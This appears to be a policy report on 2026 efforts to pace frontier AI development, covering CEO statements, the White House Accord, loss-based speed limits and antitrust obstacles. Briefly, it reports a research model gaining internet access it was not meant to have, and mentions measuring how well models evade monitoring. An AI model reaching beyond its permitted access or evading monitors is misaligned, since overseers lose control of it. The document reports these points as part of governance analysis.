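2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments work with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, to extend the effort worldwide.

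Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. Governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

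Competition from China limits how far the second step can go. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers. With an eight-month lead, for example, American developers could slow down by up to eight months in total. Anthropic's policy chief called the same day for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. A ban could lengthen the lead and give American companies more time to slow down, but it would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

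### Endorsements and objections

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but "the details need working through."

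None of the three named a speed or a date, but Altman did promise to give outside evaluators access too. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers, so Musk is its supplier as well as its rival.

Berkowitz lists no endorsement that day from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, although Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the July statement. He adds that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way. These absences matter more than another endorsement would, because a well-funded developer left out of a slowdown could use it to catch up.

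The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it. He also questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. A company that sincerely wants joint restraint could still refuse to slow down alone, but Sacks challenged the two companies together. If both wanted to slow down, the remaining obstacles were other rivals,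 verification and antitrust law.

### What the companies did

Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In November, the organizers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cited that decision against the company. The June essay argued that pausing alone would achieve little, which is a reason for such a change. The decision fits an assurance game in which Anthropic expected others to race, but it fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because there a company that holds back alone loses money.

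OpenAI stopped some work without waiting for its rivals. In August it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It restarted frontier training with no live internet access.

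The September pause probably weakened OpenAI's position only slightly. In Gan's model of the AI race, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Losing 11 days would reduce an even chance of winning to about 49.3 percent. For a $100 billion prize, that is an expected loss of about $0.7 billion, a substantial sum but much less than a long pause would cost.

OpenAI's own safety problems gave it reasons to pause regardless of what its rivals did. A company might halt an unsafe experiment to protect its customers, its reputation or its staff. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay, but not that it would join a long slowdown under a rule shared with its rivals.

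Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. That commitment could be expensive, but OpenAI had another way to pay for the race, as it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay also meant that it did not yet have to explain its large losses to new shareholders.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

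1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
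4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions possible future laws, but it creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and no limit on speed so, according to Gan's model, it would not slow the race.

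Outside auditors could help with pacing, because developers in an assurance game need evidence about their rivals. But under the accord, the auditors check safety controls, not the rate of progress, and report to the audited company's board. Anthropic would learn nothing from an audit of OpenAI unless OpenAI or the auditor published the result.

Amodei called the accord "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a range of products, including a new personal assistant, on the day of the signing. The day before, Reuters had reported on Anthropic's draft offer to investors, which described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." None of this broke the accord, because a company can follow all four commitments while developing as fast as it likes.

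### Can developers agree on what to limit?

A joint limit on speed requires a measure of progress that rivals accept and can check. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a short piece of text). If it gave a probability of pᵢ to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity, also called its loss, over N tokens is

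−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

A lower number means better predictions. At 0.7, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, because e^0.7 is about 2.

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on log-perplexity and other measurements, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70.

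He also published OpenAI's own results for 13 models, though he acknowledged that they would help competitors judge the company's position. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a developer would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in less than seven weeks instead of about 11 months. The acceleration began around February, before most of the calls for pacing, so we can't use it to judge whether the promises made in September had any effect.

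Companies would first have to make their loss figures comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, so each has a total loss of 91. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.51. A limit that barred losses below 0.60 would stop the second model and allow the first, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

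Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

First, loss leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning after the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but on a combined measure of capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

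Second, a company could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on the first stage would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and he cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

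Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are overall, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise argues for tracking AI's share of the work of developing new models.

These measures would be harder to check from outside. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, it kept the right to say whether Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusions without seeing most of the facts behind them. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's judgment.

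The forecasting group behind some of Gan's inputs supports a loss limit despite its faults. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a company could cheat. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite loss on any test containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might disagree about less obvious changes, and Pachocki did not say who would settle such disputes.

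Larsen and colleagues are more worried about research that companies complete but don't use. Under a limit, rivals would still have reason to look for better training methods, to advance quickly once the limit rose or somebody broke it. Others might also steal the unused methods. The limit could slow the release of powerful models while developers still paid, in secret, for the same research.

Other designs would restrict research more directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This would delay the use of each new model in developing the next. Companies could still buy more computing power and hire more people to make up for using older models.

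### Why an agreement might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. Courts judge most of these agreements by weighing their benefits and harms to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a court might see a joint pause in AI development as an agreement to limit output.

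He compares several versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models.

| Version | How a pause happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer has its own contract with the same auditor, which runs tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate |
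| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, possibly illegal *per se* |

Verification and penalties make a pause more credible to rivals, but they also make it easier for a court to find that the rivals have an agreement. A pause therefore carries less legal risk the less it resembles enforceable, coordinated restraint. Pachocki's plan may reduce this risk if each company adopts the limits individually, but a court might still find an agreement if each did so only because the others had promised to do the same.

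Companies may not be able to defend a pause by saying that it makes AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because an AI catastrophe could harm people who never bought anything from them. But the developers would first have to risk years of litigation and triple damages.

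By September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company were already facing a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs claim that the agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The allegation doesn't prove that any agreement exists, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage one.

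### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of legal protection argue that legal uncertainty deters even cooperation that courts would allow. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbors for safety work, modeled on an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes a similar case for joint safety testing and pooled resources. These activities need less protection than a joint pause because they don't directly limit what companies sell.

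AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". The objection is that, under an exemption, incumbents could cite safety to justify setting standards that newcomers can't afford to meet or delaying products that would have lowered prices.

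That objection is strongest against a broad exemption. If the law protected any agreement that companies described as safety work, they might agree to restrict hiring, as Silicon Valley companies did in the no-poaching case. A narrow exemption could cover only capability limits that outside auditors verify, and exclude agreements on prices, pay and the treatment of new competitors.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption from antitrust law but think guidance from regulators would help. For example, companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether it would object. One expert warns that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another argues that regulators lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The Chamber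 does not name the experts, so readers can't tell whether any of them has a stake in the dispute.

Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach certain levels of capability. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, and a company that wanted to race could not opt out. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Altman says OpenAI can address safety without waiting for an exemption. That is true of steps it can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but it cannot impose a binding limit on all frontier developers by itself.

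### Do the developers really prefer restraint?

A developer's call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence that it plans to hold back, because a developer that plans to race has reason to say the same thing. In the opening assurance game, a developer that races makes $38.3 billion on average if its rival holds back, but only $5 billion if its rival races too. A developer that holds back also does better if its rival does the same.

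The leader may have an additional reason to support a limit if it would preserve its lead. Suppose two developers racing for the $100 billion prize have even chances of winning, and each would keep $25 billion on average after costs. A joint limit would cut their costs to $5 billion each but give the leader an 80 percent chance of winning. The leader would then keep $75 billion on average, and the follower only $15 billion. The follower would accept the limit only if its own chance of winning under it were more than 30 percent.

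This supports Karpf's suspicion of Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with Amodei. Rivals that are behind would normally resist a rule that kept them there, so their support is somewhat better evidence than Anthropic's. It is weaker evidence than it could be because they didn't agree on a particular limit, and each could have imagined one that suited it. They may also have hoped to calm the public or avoid harsher laws.

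Past experience also gives reason for caution. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused. The 2026 statements are more informative because many laboratory leaders made them, but those leaders also have more to gain from how the rules turn out.

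The most convincing evidence that a company is willing to slow down would be a sacrifice that benefits it only if others are willing too. Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's loss curve comes closest, since it helped rivals and made a common limit easier to design. Kaplan then released Anthropic's data in return. But each company gave up far less by disclosing this than it would by holding back a better model for several months, so it is unclear whether either would accept a limit that required such a delay.

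### What pacing would leave alone

Developers may sincerely want to avoid a shared disaster and still want to beat one another in business. In his September essay, Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He also describes Anthropic's long-standing aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic, and argues that the risks depend on how companies build AI. That argument supports building AI more carefully, but it doesn't call for companies to stop competing to sell it.

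The proposals concern model capabilities, the use of AI in research and companies' safety checks. They don't cap research budgets, researchers' pay or data center construction. Larsen and colleagues mention moving computing power away from capability research, but companies could do that without buying fewer chips. A company could accept a limit on its best model and still outbid a rival for staff or build more capacity than the market needs.

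Pacing might save developers some money indirectly, by giving them more time to earn back the cost of training each model before it becomes outdated. But companies might spend the savings on lower prices, more salespeople or research for the next permitted advance. Nvidia's signature on the accord is a small sign of how little the companies have promised to cut back, since an agreement to build fewer data centers would have reduced its sales.
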